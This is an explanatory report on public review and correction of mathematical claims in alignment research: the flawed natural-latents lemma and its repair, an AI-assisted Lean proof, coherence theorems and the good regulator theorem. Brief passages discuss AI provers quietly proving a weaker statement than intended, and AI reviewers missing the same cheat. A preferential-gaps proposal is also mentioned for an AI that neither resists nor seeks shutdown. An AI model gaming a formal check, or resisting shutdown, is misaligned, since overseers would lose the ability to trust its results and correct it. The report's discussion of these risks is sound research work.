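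The effort of writing public reviews is a more serious obstacle. Shah did give detailed feedback on work he found promising, but usually on papers, and he sent it to the authors privately. He estimated that publishing it would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to make it understandable to people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. A specialist can point out in one sentence that a lemma needs a stronger assumption, but explaining to everyone else why the assumption matters might take a page. So the people who later have to decide whether to trust a result probably can't see some of the best checking in the field.

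A member of the LessWrong team answered that researchers were free to write whatever kind of review they preferred, and that the habit could grow from year to year. The team member suspected that detailed reviews were more useful soon after publication and big-picture judgments more useful two years later, but still wanted somebody to have examined "all of the fiddly pieces" before a post went into a book of lasting work. They noted that this had sometimes happened in a private document before the author posted anything. The rules of the Annual Review do not require such an examination at any stage.

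Other commenters proposed larger changes. One wanted authors to label posts as research and reviewers to fill in structured forms. The Forum would rank those posts by reviewers' ratings and citations, and ignore ordinary votes. Posts would rise slowly, since busy researchers might need a week or more to review them, but they could stay in view for longer. That would suit proofs better than the current front page does.

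Another commenter was considering a journal that paid for careful reviews. It would reject unsuitable papers within about a week and return the first reviews within two weeks, when four months was considered good at existing venues. The person who wanted structured forms preferred to spend the money on reviews at LessWrong and the Forum, because a new journal would divide researchers' attention.

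The team did not turn the Annual Review into a separate process for alignment. The rules for the round that began in December 2025 cover posts on every subject. In January 2026, the team again asked for more thorough reviews in *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review*. The team also invited users who knew of a good response published elsewhere to write a short review linking to it and explaining its main point. The idea of paying reviewers went ahead outside the Forum. In October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that a journal which pays its reviewers and credits them for their reviews was open for submissions.

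## What happened when an important proof turned out to be wrong?

The best-documented error in agency theory concerns natural latents. In August 2025, John Wentworth and David Lorell posted a proof that they expected to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on the subject. Two readers found a fatal flaw about two months later, and nobody proved the theorem until August 2026. Wentworth, Lorell and their readers discussed the flaw, the attempted repairs and the new proof mostly in public comments, so anyone can see who checked what, and how.

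### Two kinds of natural latent

A natural latent accounts for everything that two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, have in common, and an agent can work it out from either set alone. Real data almost never meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell let each condition fail by a small error $\epsilon$. They have done this in two ways, which give two kinds of latent $\Lambda$:

| Condition | Stochastic natural latent | Deterministic natural latent |
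|---|---|---|
| Mediation | $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon$ | $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon$ |
| Redundancy, from $X_1$ | $I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)\le\epsilon$ | $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\epsilon$ |
| Redundancy, from $X_2$ | $I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)\le\epsilon$ | $H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\epsilon$ |

Here $I(A;B\mid C)$ is the information that $A$ and $B$ share once $C$ is known, and $H(A\mid C)$ is the uncertainty about $A$ that remains once $C$ is known. With a stochastic latent, $X_2$ adds almost no information about $\Lambda$ once $X_1$ is known. If the latent is deterministic, $X_1$ leaves almost no uncertainty about $\Lambda$, so neither $X_2$ nor any other source can add much. Every deterministic natural latent is therefore also a stochastic one.

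Not every stochastic natural latent is deterministic. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ each be 500 rolls of the same biased die. Both batches give nearly the same estimate of the bias, so the second adds little to the first, and the bias is roughly a stochastic natural latent. It is not a deterministic one, because 500 rolls are too few to determine its later decimal places. Attaching an irrelevant coin flip to a deterministic latent also makes it non-deterministic. The result still meets the stochastic conditions, but no observation reveals how the coin landed.

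Deterministic latents are more useful in theory. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains that any two of them over the same observations approximately determine each other, so there is essentially only one. Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, because a researcher can look for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. A theorem connecting the two kinds would let researchers search for stochastic latents and use them to reason about deterministic ones.

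With zero error, it is easy to prove that if a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. The possible values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ fall into separate blocks, and the two variables are independent within each block. The block's label is then a deterministic natural latent. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that if a stochastic natural latent exists with a small error $\epsilon$, then a deterministic one exists with an error of about the same size. They would have accepted $2\epsilon$ or $3\epsilon$, and would have used their own judgement for anything much larger.

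### The August proof

Several readers discussed the bounty, and one offered a family of distributions in which every deterministic latent the reader had tried had more than five times the stochastic error. Someone replied, pointing out a false statement in the argument. The reader admitted the mistake and corrected the example. The reader later found a better latent for it, with about 2.5 times the error, but added that examples with a ratio above five were still easy to find. Nobody claimed the bounty, and on 22 August Wentworth and Lorell closed it with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, in which the deterministic errors were at most $9\epsilon$.

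The proof had two stages. The first resampled $\Lambda$, replacing it with a new latent $\Lambda'$ drawn at random from $P[\Lambda\mid X_2]$. Since $\Lambda'$ depends only on $X_2$, it meets one of the redundancy conditions exactly.

The second stage improved this latent until no error could be reduced without increasing another. Wentworth and Lorell showed that if two values of such a latent were both possible for the same $X_2$, they were interchangeable under the three conditions, so merging them made no error worse. After all such merges, each value of $X_2$ was compatible with only one value of the latent, so the latent was a function of $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell were surprised and pleased that this worked, and planned to largely abandon stochastic latents.

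The argument required the new latent in the first stage to have small errors. This relied on a lemma from an earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. According to the lemma, if $\Lambda$ meets both redundancy conditions to within $\epsilon$, then $\Lambda'$, which meets the condition for $X_2$ exactly, also meets the one for $X_1$ to within $9\epsilon$. This is plausible because $\Lambda$ contains almost nothing about the observations except what $X_1$ and $X_2$ both reveal, so redrawing it from $X_2$ should change very little. The post called the claim intuitive but surprisingly tricky to prove.

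### How two readers found the flaw

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty as part of a project with Dovetail, a research group, and Harwood had already joined the discussion of it. The proof appeared just before they started, so they decided to work through it and look for a factor smaller than 9. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days confirming it.

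A numerical test revealed the flaw. In the comments on the lemma, one of the pair recalled that they had worked through the proof carefully and felt confident of every step. Before trying to prove a tighter bound, they looked for numerical evidence that one existed, and their program produced a distribution that broke the bound they already had. The commenter was "totally convinced" that this was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it in the code before starting to doubt the lemma.

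Wentworth and Lorell had made the same assumption. Their post cited numerical searches as support, with a plot in which the new error never seemed to exceed about $8\epsilon$. They later said they had found similar counterexamples, in which almost all the probability was on a single outcome, and had also attributed them to numerical error. Gillen and Harwood settled the question with SymPy, a program that can calculate to as many digits as the user asks for. SymPy turned out to have a bug that occasionally caused trouble, and they eventually switched to Mathematica.

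Another comment under the lemma, apparently written before anyone knew of the flaw, came close to locating it. The reader wrote that the first part of the proof felt "like magic" and that they were "kinda suspicious of it", but that everything else made sense. The authors agreed that the technique was powerful. A careful journal referee might well have missed the flaw too, since two people who had studied every step believed the proof until a calculation contradicted it.

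### Why the approximation fails

Wentworth and Lorell measure errors with KL divergence, which shows how badly one probability distribution, $Q$, stands in for another, $P$:

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is not symmetric, and it does not obey the triangle inequality, so one cannot bound the divergence from $A$ to $C$ by adding up the divergences from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$. The authors got round this by replacing it with a quantity that behaves like ordinary squared distance:

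$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)\approx 2\sum_x\left(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2$$

With this substitution the lemma is easy to prove. Three steps, each of length at most $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in suitable units, connect the two endpoints. The total distance is therefore at most $3\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and its square is at most $9\epsilon$.

The substitution is good only when $P$ and $Q$ are close together, so the authors first made the errors smaller by replacing the latent with one that usually shows a blank and only occasionally shows the original value. If it shows the original value one time in a thousand, every error becomes a thousand times smaller. A bound that holds for all tiny errors therefore holds for all errors, and this part of the argument is sound.

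The mistake was to assume that tiny errors make the approximation accurate. It is accurate only if $Q(x)/P(x)$ is close to 1. The shrinking multiplies the probabilities of the non-blank outcomes by the same factor in both distributions, so it leaves their ratio unchanged.

A pair of two-outcome distributions shows the problem. Let $P=(z,\,1-z)$ and $Q=(4z,\,1-4z)$, and let $z$ go to zero. The two distributions become almost identical, because both put nearly all their probability on the second outcome, but the first outcome is always four times as likely under $Q$. For small $z$,

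$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=-z\ln 4+(1-z)\ln\frac{1-z}{1-4z}\approx(3-\ln 4)\,z\approx1.61z,$$

while the approximation gives about $2(\sqrt{4z}-\sqrt{z})^2=2z$. The ratio of the two tends to $(3-\ln 4)/2$, or about 0.81.

| $z$ | KL divergence | Approximation | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.2263 | 0.2606 | 0.868 |
| 0.01 | 0.01660 | 0.02046 | 0.811 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001614 | 0.0002000 | 0.807 |

If the approximation were valid, the last column would approach 1. Gillen and Harwood made the same point about the next term in the series, which the proof had dropped. The authors first replied that this term also goes to zero, so the flaw was not obviously fatal. The term does go to zero, but the terms they had kept do so just as fast, so the dropped part never becomes negligible by comparison. The authors accepted this in their next update.

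An error of 19% would not matter much, since a slightly larger constant could absorb it. The trouble comes when $Q$ makes the rare outcome less likely than $P$ does. With $Q=(kz,\,1-kz)$, the ratio tends to

$$\frac{k-1-\ln k}{2(\sqrt{k}-1)^2}.$$

When $k$ is one ten-thousandth, the KL divergence is about 4.2 times the approximation, and the ratio grows without limit as $k$ approaches zero. A distribution can be very close to another in ordinary distance and still be a terrible substitute for it, because it gives almost no probability to an outcome that sometimes happens.

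Resampling can produce this situation. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ each be 0 or 1, with both values about equally likely. They always agree, except that with a tiny probability $c$ we get $X_1=0$ and $X_2=1$. Let $\Lambda$ be a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, when $X_1=1$, and 0 when $X_1=0$. Someone who knows $X_1$ learns nothing more about $\Lambda$ from $X_2$, so one redundancy error is zero. Someone who sees only $X_2=1$ expects a coin flip, which is wrong only in the rare mismatch, so the other error is about $c\ln 2$.

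When the latent is redrawn from $X_2$, $\Lambda'$ becomes a coin flip in the rare mismatch and comes up 1 half the time. Given only $X_1=0$, the probability of a 1 is about $c$, so each time this happens it adds roughly $\ln(1/c)$ to the error. The new error is about $c\left(\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1c-0.19\right)$, which is 9.7 times the old error when $c$ is one in a million and nearly 20 times when it is one in a trillion. The lemma also assumed that every combination of values is possible, but replacing the zeros here with small enough positive probabilities would meet that assumption and change the errors arbitrarily little.

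Gillen and Harwood's first counterexample gave a new error more than 10 times the larger of the two old ones, above the lemma's limit of 9 times. They soon found another in which this ratio goes to infinity. The lemma's authors ran their own version of the code and confirmed that the bound failed by more as they raised one of the parameters. Replacing 9 with a larger constant would therefore not have been enough to fix the lemma.

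### Repairs in public

The authors replied to the comment reporting the flaw, saying they would spend the day looking into it and post what they found. They left eight updates, numbered 0 to 7. In the first, they congratulated Gillen and Harwood for doing the exact calculation. By the fourth, they were more than 80% confident that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

They first considered measuring error by comparing only what two distributions predict about the observations, ignoring the latent. A commenter asked whether this made the redundancy conditions trivial. It did, because the distribution that stands in for $P$ there already has the right probabilities for $X_1$ and $X_2$ and differs only in how the latent depends on them, so the new error would always be zero. The authors agreed that this version did not work. Another reader pointed out that an agent may learn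 the latent's value and then make predictions from it, and that the new measure could miss errors that appear only then.

One of the two people who found the flaw doubted that a new measure was necessary. The lemma was false, but the conjecture it was meant to support might still be true. A week of searching had turned up no case where the best deterministic latent had more than twice the error of the best stochastic one.

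The authors then conjectured that one could impose several conditions on a distribution in turn, and that the errors would simply add up. Lorell found numerical counterexamples to the most general version. The last update gave a proof for the two redundancy conditions, which the authors had reached with help from a language model. Let $Q$ be the distribution after imposing one condition on $P$, $S$ the distribution after imposing the other, and $R$ the distribution after imposing both in turn. Then

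$$D_{KL}(P\|R)\le D_{KL}(P\|Q)+D_{KL}(P\|S).$$

This is true but weaker than the lemma, because it measures everything from the original distribution. In the coin-flip example, the problematic event is a latent of 1 when $X_1=0$, which never happens under $P$ and so adds nothing to the left-hand side. The lemma needed a bound that still held after resampling had made the event possible.

On 31 October 2025, about two weeks after the flaw came to light, Lorell posted a valid version of the lemma that used Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares each of two distributions with their average, $M=(U+V)/2$:

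$$JS(U\|V)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(U\|M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(V\|M)$$

The average gives every outcome at least half the probability that $U$ or $V$ gives it, so no outcome can incur an unlimited penalty. The square root of this divergence also obeys the triangle inequality, so the argument in three short steps works without approximation. If the original redundancy errors are $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, resampling from $X_1$ removes the first and leaves the second at no more than $(2\sqrt{\epsilon_1}+\sqrt{\epsilon_2})^2$. When both errors equal $\epsilon$, this bound is again $9\epsilon$. The same reasoning bounds the mediation error.

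Lorell was not sure whether to move the rest of the theory to the new measure, which looked somewhat ad hoc to him. One reader objected that KL divergence is asymmetric for a good reason, because it measures how much worse it is to use a false distribution in place of the true one, and that anyone who wants it to be symmetric has probably picked the wrong tool. Another asked what this would mean for an agent's subjective probabilities, where neither distribution is the true one. A third had an AI model write a program to look for counterexamples. The program found none, but the reader had not read the code and so warned everybody not to rely on the result.

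The October proof repaired the lemma but left the theorem unproved. The second stage of the August argument used formulas specific to KL divergence, and the authors eventually added a note to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* saying they had been unable to repair the argument.

Gillen and Harwood kept working on the conjecture part-time, and Harwood had funding from ARIA, a British government research agency. They noted that three simple latents are always available: a constant, a copy of $X_1$ and a copy of $X_2$. Their total deterministic errors are $I(X_1;X_2)$, $H(X_1\mid X_2)$ and $H(X_2\mid X_1)$ respectively, so the best deterministic latent has an error no larger than the smallest of these. Gillen and Harwood hoped to show that every stochastic latent has an error of at least some fixed fraction of that smallest value, which would have proved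 the conjecture.

A commenter showed that this could not work in general. The counterexample was two strings of $2k$ random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but each of the three quantities equals $k$ bits. Gillen and Harwood thanked the commenter.

They had more success collecting evidence. When $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both fair yes-or-no variables, they almost proved that the deterministic errors add up to at most about 1.82 times the stochastic ones. They had shown that their formula for the best stochastic latent was a local optimum, but had not ruled out a better one elsewhere. Searches over variables with three values gave ratios of around 1.79. They thought an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two.

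### Did the September paper depend on the lemma?

Wentworth and Lorell put *Natural Latents*, dated 5 September 2025, on arXiv after the faulty proof but before the flaw was discovered. It overhauls a paper they had written in March for the ILIAD conference proceedings. They considered the March paper mediocre, mainly because it used stochastic latents, which give a less satisfying guarantee that one agent's concepts will translate into another's. The August theorem seemed to let them use deterministic latents throughout without losing generality.

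The false lemma does not affect the theorems in the September paper because their proofs do not use it. Wentworth and Lorell define redundancy from the start by the deterministic condition, $H(\Lambda\mid X_i)\le\epsilon$, and then prove the translation guarantee using a few general rules for combining approximate independence conditions. None of these rules involves resampling.

The paper lost a reason to think that its definition covers enough cases. If a stochastic latent could exist with no deterministic one nearby, the theorems would not apply to it. The paper's informal examples are more vulnerable than its theorems. In one, Wentworth and Lorell say they expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls. The bias does not meet the paper's definition, because the rolls leave its later digits almost entirely uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell had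 made this point when they announced the bounty. The example needs either a rounded version of the bias or a theorem guaranteeing that something like it exists.

The forum post announcing the paper had mentioned the August theorem as background. The authors added a correction to the post, saying that the problem was still open. They do not appear to have revised the paper on arXiv. The paper's mathematics did not require a revision, but a reader who finds only the arXiv version will not learn that the die example was in doubt.

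### A proof in Lean

On 11 August 2026, almost a year after the faulty proof, Lorell announced a new one. He had spent about a month trying ways to use AI models to find proofs and write them in Lean. For any two observed variables with finitely many values, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent whose errors sum to at most a constant $C$ times the sum of the stochastic errors of any other latent. The same constant works for every distribution, and the proof gives $C=1771$.

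The constant of 1771 is much worse than the 9 that Wentworth and Lorell once thought they had. If the stochastic errors add up to a thousandth of a bit, the theorem allows deterministic errors of 1.77 bits, more than the information in a coin flip. A constant of 2 would allow only 0.002 bits. Since Gillen and Harwood's three simple latents already limit the deterministic error, the theorem adds something new only when the stochastic errors are extremely small. It still proves that a finite constant exists, so the ratio of deterministic to stochastic error can't grow forever across a sequence of distributions, the way it did for the lemma.

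Readers improved the result in the comments. One used Anthropic's model Fable to lower the constant to 698 and later reported 96, the lowest figure posted so far, adding that single digits might not be far off. Lorell's experiments had suggested that the true constant was about 1.838, close to Gillen and Harwood's figure. A reader doubted this and posted work showing that it is at least 1.948, so the earlier searches had missed the worst cases. The true value lies between 1.948 and 96. The same reader, with help from GPT-5.6, also extended the theorem to any number of observed variables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

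Another reader wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and has redundancy errors at most a constant factor larger. A commenter posted a refutation by Claude Opus 5. Let $X_1$ be a fair coin flip and $X_2$ a copy of it that is wrong with probability $q$. Let the stochastic latent equal $X_1$ with a small probability $\lambda$ and otherwise be blank. It mediates very slightly better than a constant latent, and its redundancy errors total only $\lambda h(q)$, where $h(q)$ is the uncertainty about whether the copy is wrong.

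A deterministic latent that mediates at least as well cannot be constant, so its redundancy errors are at least $h(q)$. The ratio is therefore at least $1/\lambda$, which can be arbitrarily large. Unlike a deterministic latent, which must take one of two options, a stochastic latent can mix them in any proportion. Lorell's theorem avoids the problem by adding the three errors together, which allows the constant latent because its slightly worse mediation adds little to the total. The reader who had proposed the stronger version accepted that it was false and started on a weaker one.

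### Does the Lean theorem mean what it should?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement written in the file, but not that this statement is the one the author intended. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this gap with several AI translations of mathematics. One commenter had a team of AI models look for tricks in the code and compare the statement with the intended theorem. The models found nothing wrong, and the commenter concluded that the proof was probably real. Another reader was not reassured, arguing that a model that reads another model's text may start reasoning the same way and overlook the same cheat. A third said that, in their experience, an AI could easily prove something other than the intended theorem, even when the proof was simple.

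The best answer came from a reader who had written a formal version of the conjecture by hand before Lorell's announcement. This reader knew that models sometimes add assumptions to make a proof easier. A short piece of connecting code derived the handwritten statement from Lorell's proof, and the reader ran the result through comparator, a tool that is harder to fool than Lean's ordinary checks. The proof therefore covered two people's separate translations of the conjecture. Another reader reviewed the main statement and its underlying definitions and thought they were correct. Anyone who accepts the definitions now has to trust only Lean's kernel, the small program that checks the proof's steps.

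These checks took far less work than reading the proof would have, but each improvement required new ones. When the constant fell to 698, Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the whole project from a clean copy and confirmed that the proof contained no gaps marked for later and used only Lean's three standard axioms. But it noticed that the new constant appeared in an intermediate theorem, while the main theorems that other people would import still had 1771, so anyone using those would not yet get the improvement.

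The extension to more variables had a more serious mismatch. Lean accepted the first version because its proof was valid. The author had also read the formal statements and was happy with them, but then realised that they covered a weaker kind of natural latent than intended. An agent can recover a weak natural latent from all the observations except any one of them, and a strong one from any single observation. With two observations the two kinds are the same, so the difference did not appear in the original theorem. The author later added proofs for both kinds and for everything in between.

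Hardly anyone understands why the theorem is true. Lorell declined to write the proof out in prose because it was too ugly, and said he had not gone through its details very carefully himself. One commenter asked whether such a simple statement was so hard to prove because some intermediate theory was missing, or because the conjecture was unnatural. Lorell did not know, but hoped a simpler proof would make this clear. He expected a proof with nearly the best possible constant to reveal much more about the problem than one with a constant of 500.

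The people working on the problem also disagreed about how much it mattered. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell expected the theorem to be the foundation for almost all their later work on natural latents. A year later, one of the readers working on the formal proofs said they had spent a great many tokens on it but did not think it particularly important to the wider research programme. Another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Fable to prove the same result. Fable kept producing claimed proofs, then finding and fixing flaws in them, and the researcher gave up after a week of trying to formalise the argument in Lean. If somebody proves a small constant, this researcher intends to take as long as necessary to understand the proof.

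## Which other mathematical claims were disputed or corrected in the open?

The August 2025 proof about natural latents failed because one of its steps was false. Other claims went wrong even though the proofs behind them were sound. For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety cited several true theorems for a conclusion that none of them contains. In another case, the title of a well-known journal paper described a much stronger result than its theorem, and a forum post offered a replacement half a century later.

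### Can anyone exploit an agent that does not maximise expected utility?

An agent maximises expected utility if it gives every outcome a score, weights the scores by their probabilities and picks the option with the highest average. Many arguments about AI risk assume that advanced AI systems will behave this way. The usual justification was a family of "coherence theorems", which supposedly proved that any other agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off by its own standards and no better off in any respect. For example, someone might pay a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for the apple. They would end up with the same apple and three pennies fewer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

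In *There are no coherence theorems* (February 2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, argued that no theorem establishes this. Another user, Dan H, helped him post it to the Alignment Forum. Thornley had looked up the theorems that people cited:

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent acts as if it maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms | It does not mention losses or dominated strategies |
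| Savage | Much the same, but it derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Same gap |
| Dutch book | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss | It restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It covers neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

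The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample is an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But it may have no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No utility function can describe it, because the album would need the same score as both the egg alone and the egg plus a dollar, and the agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg without it.

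### An agent that remembers what it turned down

Suppose this agent owns the egg. A trader will offer to swap it for the album, then offer to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. The agent knows about both offers in advance.

| First offer | Second offer | The agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | None | The egg |
| Accepts | Refuses | The album |
| Accepts | Accepts | The egg, minus a dollar |

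The agent has no preference at the second offer, so its preferences alone would let it accept both offers and pay a dollar for an egg it already had. Thornley gives it a rule: never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent turned down the egg when it took the album, so it may not now take the egg minus a dollar, and it keeps the album. The rule removes only the last row of the table, and it never makes the agent act against a preference, because the agent did not prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album. The rule also leaves the preferential gap in place, and in a fresh choice between the album and the egg plus a dollar, the agent might take either.

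The argument depends on whether an agent's past choices may affect its present ones. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who published a book of money-pump arguments in 2022, holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Thornley answered that the AI debate is about how machines will behave, and that a machine could easily follow a rule that refers to its past.

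### What each side conceded

Thornley listed 14 papers and posts that contained the error, going back to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro and including Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Yudkowsky replied that he would supply the missing theorem. He would use a cycle of penny trades to enforce transitivity. Where an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction completed a money pump. Thornley answered that the penny trades rule out only cycles, which is a weaker condition than transitivity, and that his own rule blocks the second money pump.

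Other critics, including Oliver Habryka, objected to the title. One compared it to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because Arrow's theorem has assumptions. This is a fair complaint about the word "theorem", since the results in the table are all relevant to coherence, but it does not show that the inference from them is valid. A critic of the title later conceded that arguing against completeness was worthwhile.

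Thornley made more specific concessions, including one to a commenter who showed that his rule leads to bad choices after a gamble. Suppose an agent turns down $40 for an even chance of $100 or nothing, gets nothing, and can now have $39. The rule requires it to refuse, because $39 is worse than the $40 it turned down. Thornley then restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since the earlier choice.

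Thornley's defence assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming, but he also came to doubt that this was reasonable when predicting what advanced AI systems would do. Without that assumption, a commenter's money pump works against some agents whose preferences are not transitive, so Thornley accepted that advanced systems might have transitive preferences. He kept his main claim about completeness.

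Readers also disagreed with Thornley about what a preference is. Several said that decision theory describes only behaviour, and that an agent with incomplete preferences and a long memory will come to behave as if they were complete. Thornley replied that behaviour alone predicts nothing until somebody specifies what the preferences are about. An agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about the sequence of trades. He agreed that after enough varied choices his agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but said this might take a very long time or never happen.

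### A retraction and a formal reply

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth argued that an agent with incomplete preferences need not follow a dominated strategy. Nate Soares of MIRI persuaded him otherwise, and Wentworth and Lorell begin *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) by quoting the 2019 passage and calling it wrong.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two people, John and David, who share a pizza and trade it only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy best and John likes it least. John therefore vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. They can be stuck with mushroom even though both would rather have pepperoni. If each gives up his veto, they can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, and both gain. When one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can give up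 their vetoes with probabilities chosen to keep the expected amount of anchovy the same. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that an agent with such preferences has an incentive to complete them. They described the argument as intuitive and hoped somebody else would make it rigorous.

Thornley replied that the loss came from the veto rule. He proposed a rule that also looks ahead, under which an agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence is better by one of its utility functions and no worse by the others. Such an agent would accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni. Wentworth objected that a real agent does not know whether the pepperoni offer will come. Thornley answered by treating the choice to accept anchovy as a lottery over what might follow. If the agent has no idea that a better trade is possible, missing it gives the agent no reason to change its preferences.

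He did accept that a designer who plans ahead might give a short-sighted agent complete preferences, and that ordinary AI training might do the same. This leaves Wentworth and Lorell with a narrower result about how designers or training could shape an agent, though that may still be the result that matters in practice. Thornley hoped to use preferential gaps to build an AI that would neither resist nor seek shutdown.

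Sami Petersen supplied formal proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, posted on 30 August 2023. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent takes the plans that are acceptable now, rules out any that were strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point, and chooses any that remain. He proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, if it plans by working backwards from the end. He also proved that backward planning can fail to prevent such outcomes when the agent uses an older choice rule for incomplete preferences.

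Petersen then asked whether the rule would gradually complete the agent's preferences, a process he called trammelling. He showed that if an agent discovers new branches of its decision problem as it goes, no completion occurs when those branches contain no new outcomes. When they contain new outcomes, some completion can occur, but there are always some options between which the agent still chooses arbitrarily.

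After working through the post for a couple of months, Wentworth objected that the agent seems to pick a plan at the start and then act as if its preferences were complete, so all the trammelling happens at once. Petersen replied that an agent offered the same options again might choose differently, which an agent with a fixed strict preference would not do. They eventually narrowed the question to whether such an agent's behaviour would still show gaps between outcomes where someone presses the shutdown button and outcomes where nobody does. Petersen had not yet worked out how his rule would combine with the rest of Thornley's shutdown proposal. His theorems refute the claim that incomplete preferences always lead to dominated strategies, but do not show that a safe and useful AI could have such preferences.

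### What did Conant and Ashby prove?

Conant and Ashby (1970) overstated the good regulator theorem in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They wrote that making a model is "necessary" for regulation and that a successful brain must therefore model its environment. The paper appeared in the *International Journal of Systems Science*, but according to a footnote Ashby communicated it himself, so it is unclear how independent the refereeing was.

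In their setting, a system is in a random state $S$, a regulator responds with an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z=\psi(R,S)$. A thermostat, for example, responds to the weather, and the result is a room temperature. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

$$H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log p(z).$$

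Suppose the system has three equally likely states. In two of them the regulator always produces outcome $z_1$. In the third it chooses with equal probability between an action that leads to $z_1$ and one that leads to $z_3$. Outcome $z_1$ then has probability 5/6, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always produced $z_1$ in the third state too, the entropy would be zero. In general, moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one lowers the entropy, so an optimal regulator never randomizes between different outcomes in the same state. It might still randomize between actions with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count that as needless complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore takes one fixed action in each state, so $R=h(S)$ for some function $h$.

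This is true, but it has little to do with models. If one action always gives the same outcome whatever the system does, the best regulator can take that action every time and ignore the system. A constant is still a function of $S$, so this regulator qualifies as a model under the theorem. Conant and Ashby admitted that it might seem possible to make almost any assertion true "simply by adjusting the definitions", but they thought they had found a definition worth proving a theorem about.

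### The forum's replacement

The mathematician John Baez had already written a blog post trying to work out what the paper proved. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (February 2021), Wentworth called the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. He objected to its weak notion of a model and to its assumption that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, which leaves the regulator nothing to work out.

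His replacement makes the regulator store information before it knows what it will need. It first receives data $X$ about the system and keeps a summary $M$. Later it receives more data, $Y$, which determines what decision it faces, and it must act on $M$ and $Y$ alone. Wentworth proved that $M$ must be equivalent to the probability distribution $P(S\mid X)$ under four conditions:

- the regulator's decisions are optimal;
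- information arrives in at least two stages;
- the regulator stores as little as it can;
- for any two different distributions over $S$, some possible $Y$ calls for different decisions.

A forecaster who writes herself a note each morning shows how the proof works. In the afternoon she learns the price of a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and decides whether to buy it using only the note. If one morning's readings imply a 60% chance of rain and another's imply 70%, the notes must differ, because at 65p she should buy only in the second case. If two sets of readings both imply 60%, the shortest adequate note is the same for both. So if any price is possible, her note has to record the probability of rain and nothing else. If the price were always 65p, a note reading "buy" or "don't buy" would be enough, which is why the fourth condition matters.

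This is a much better reason to call something a model, although the conditions are demanding and the result does not determine how the regulator encodes the distribution. One admirer of the post wrote that they lacked the mathematical skill to evaluate it. They thought the mathematics was probably "fairly trivial" but that the post deserved to become a paper.

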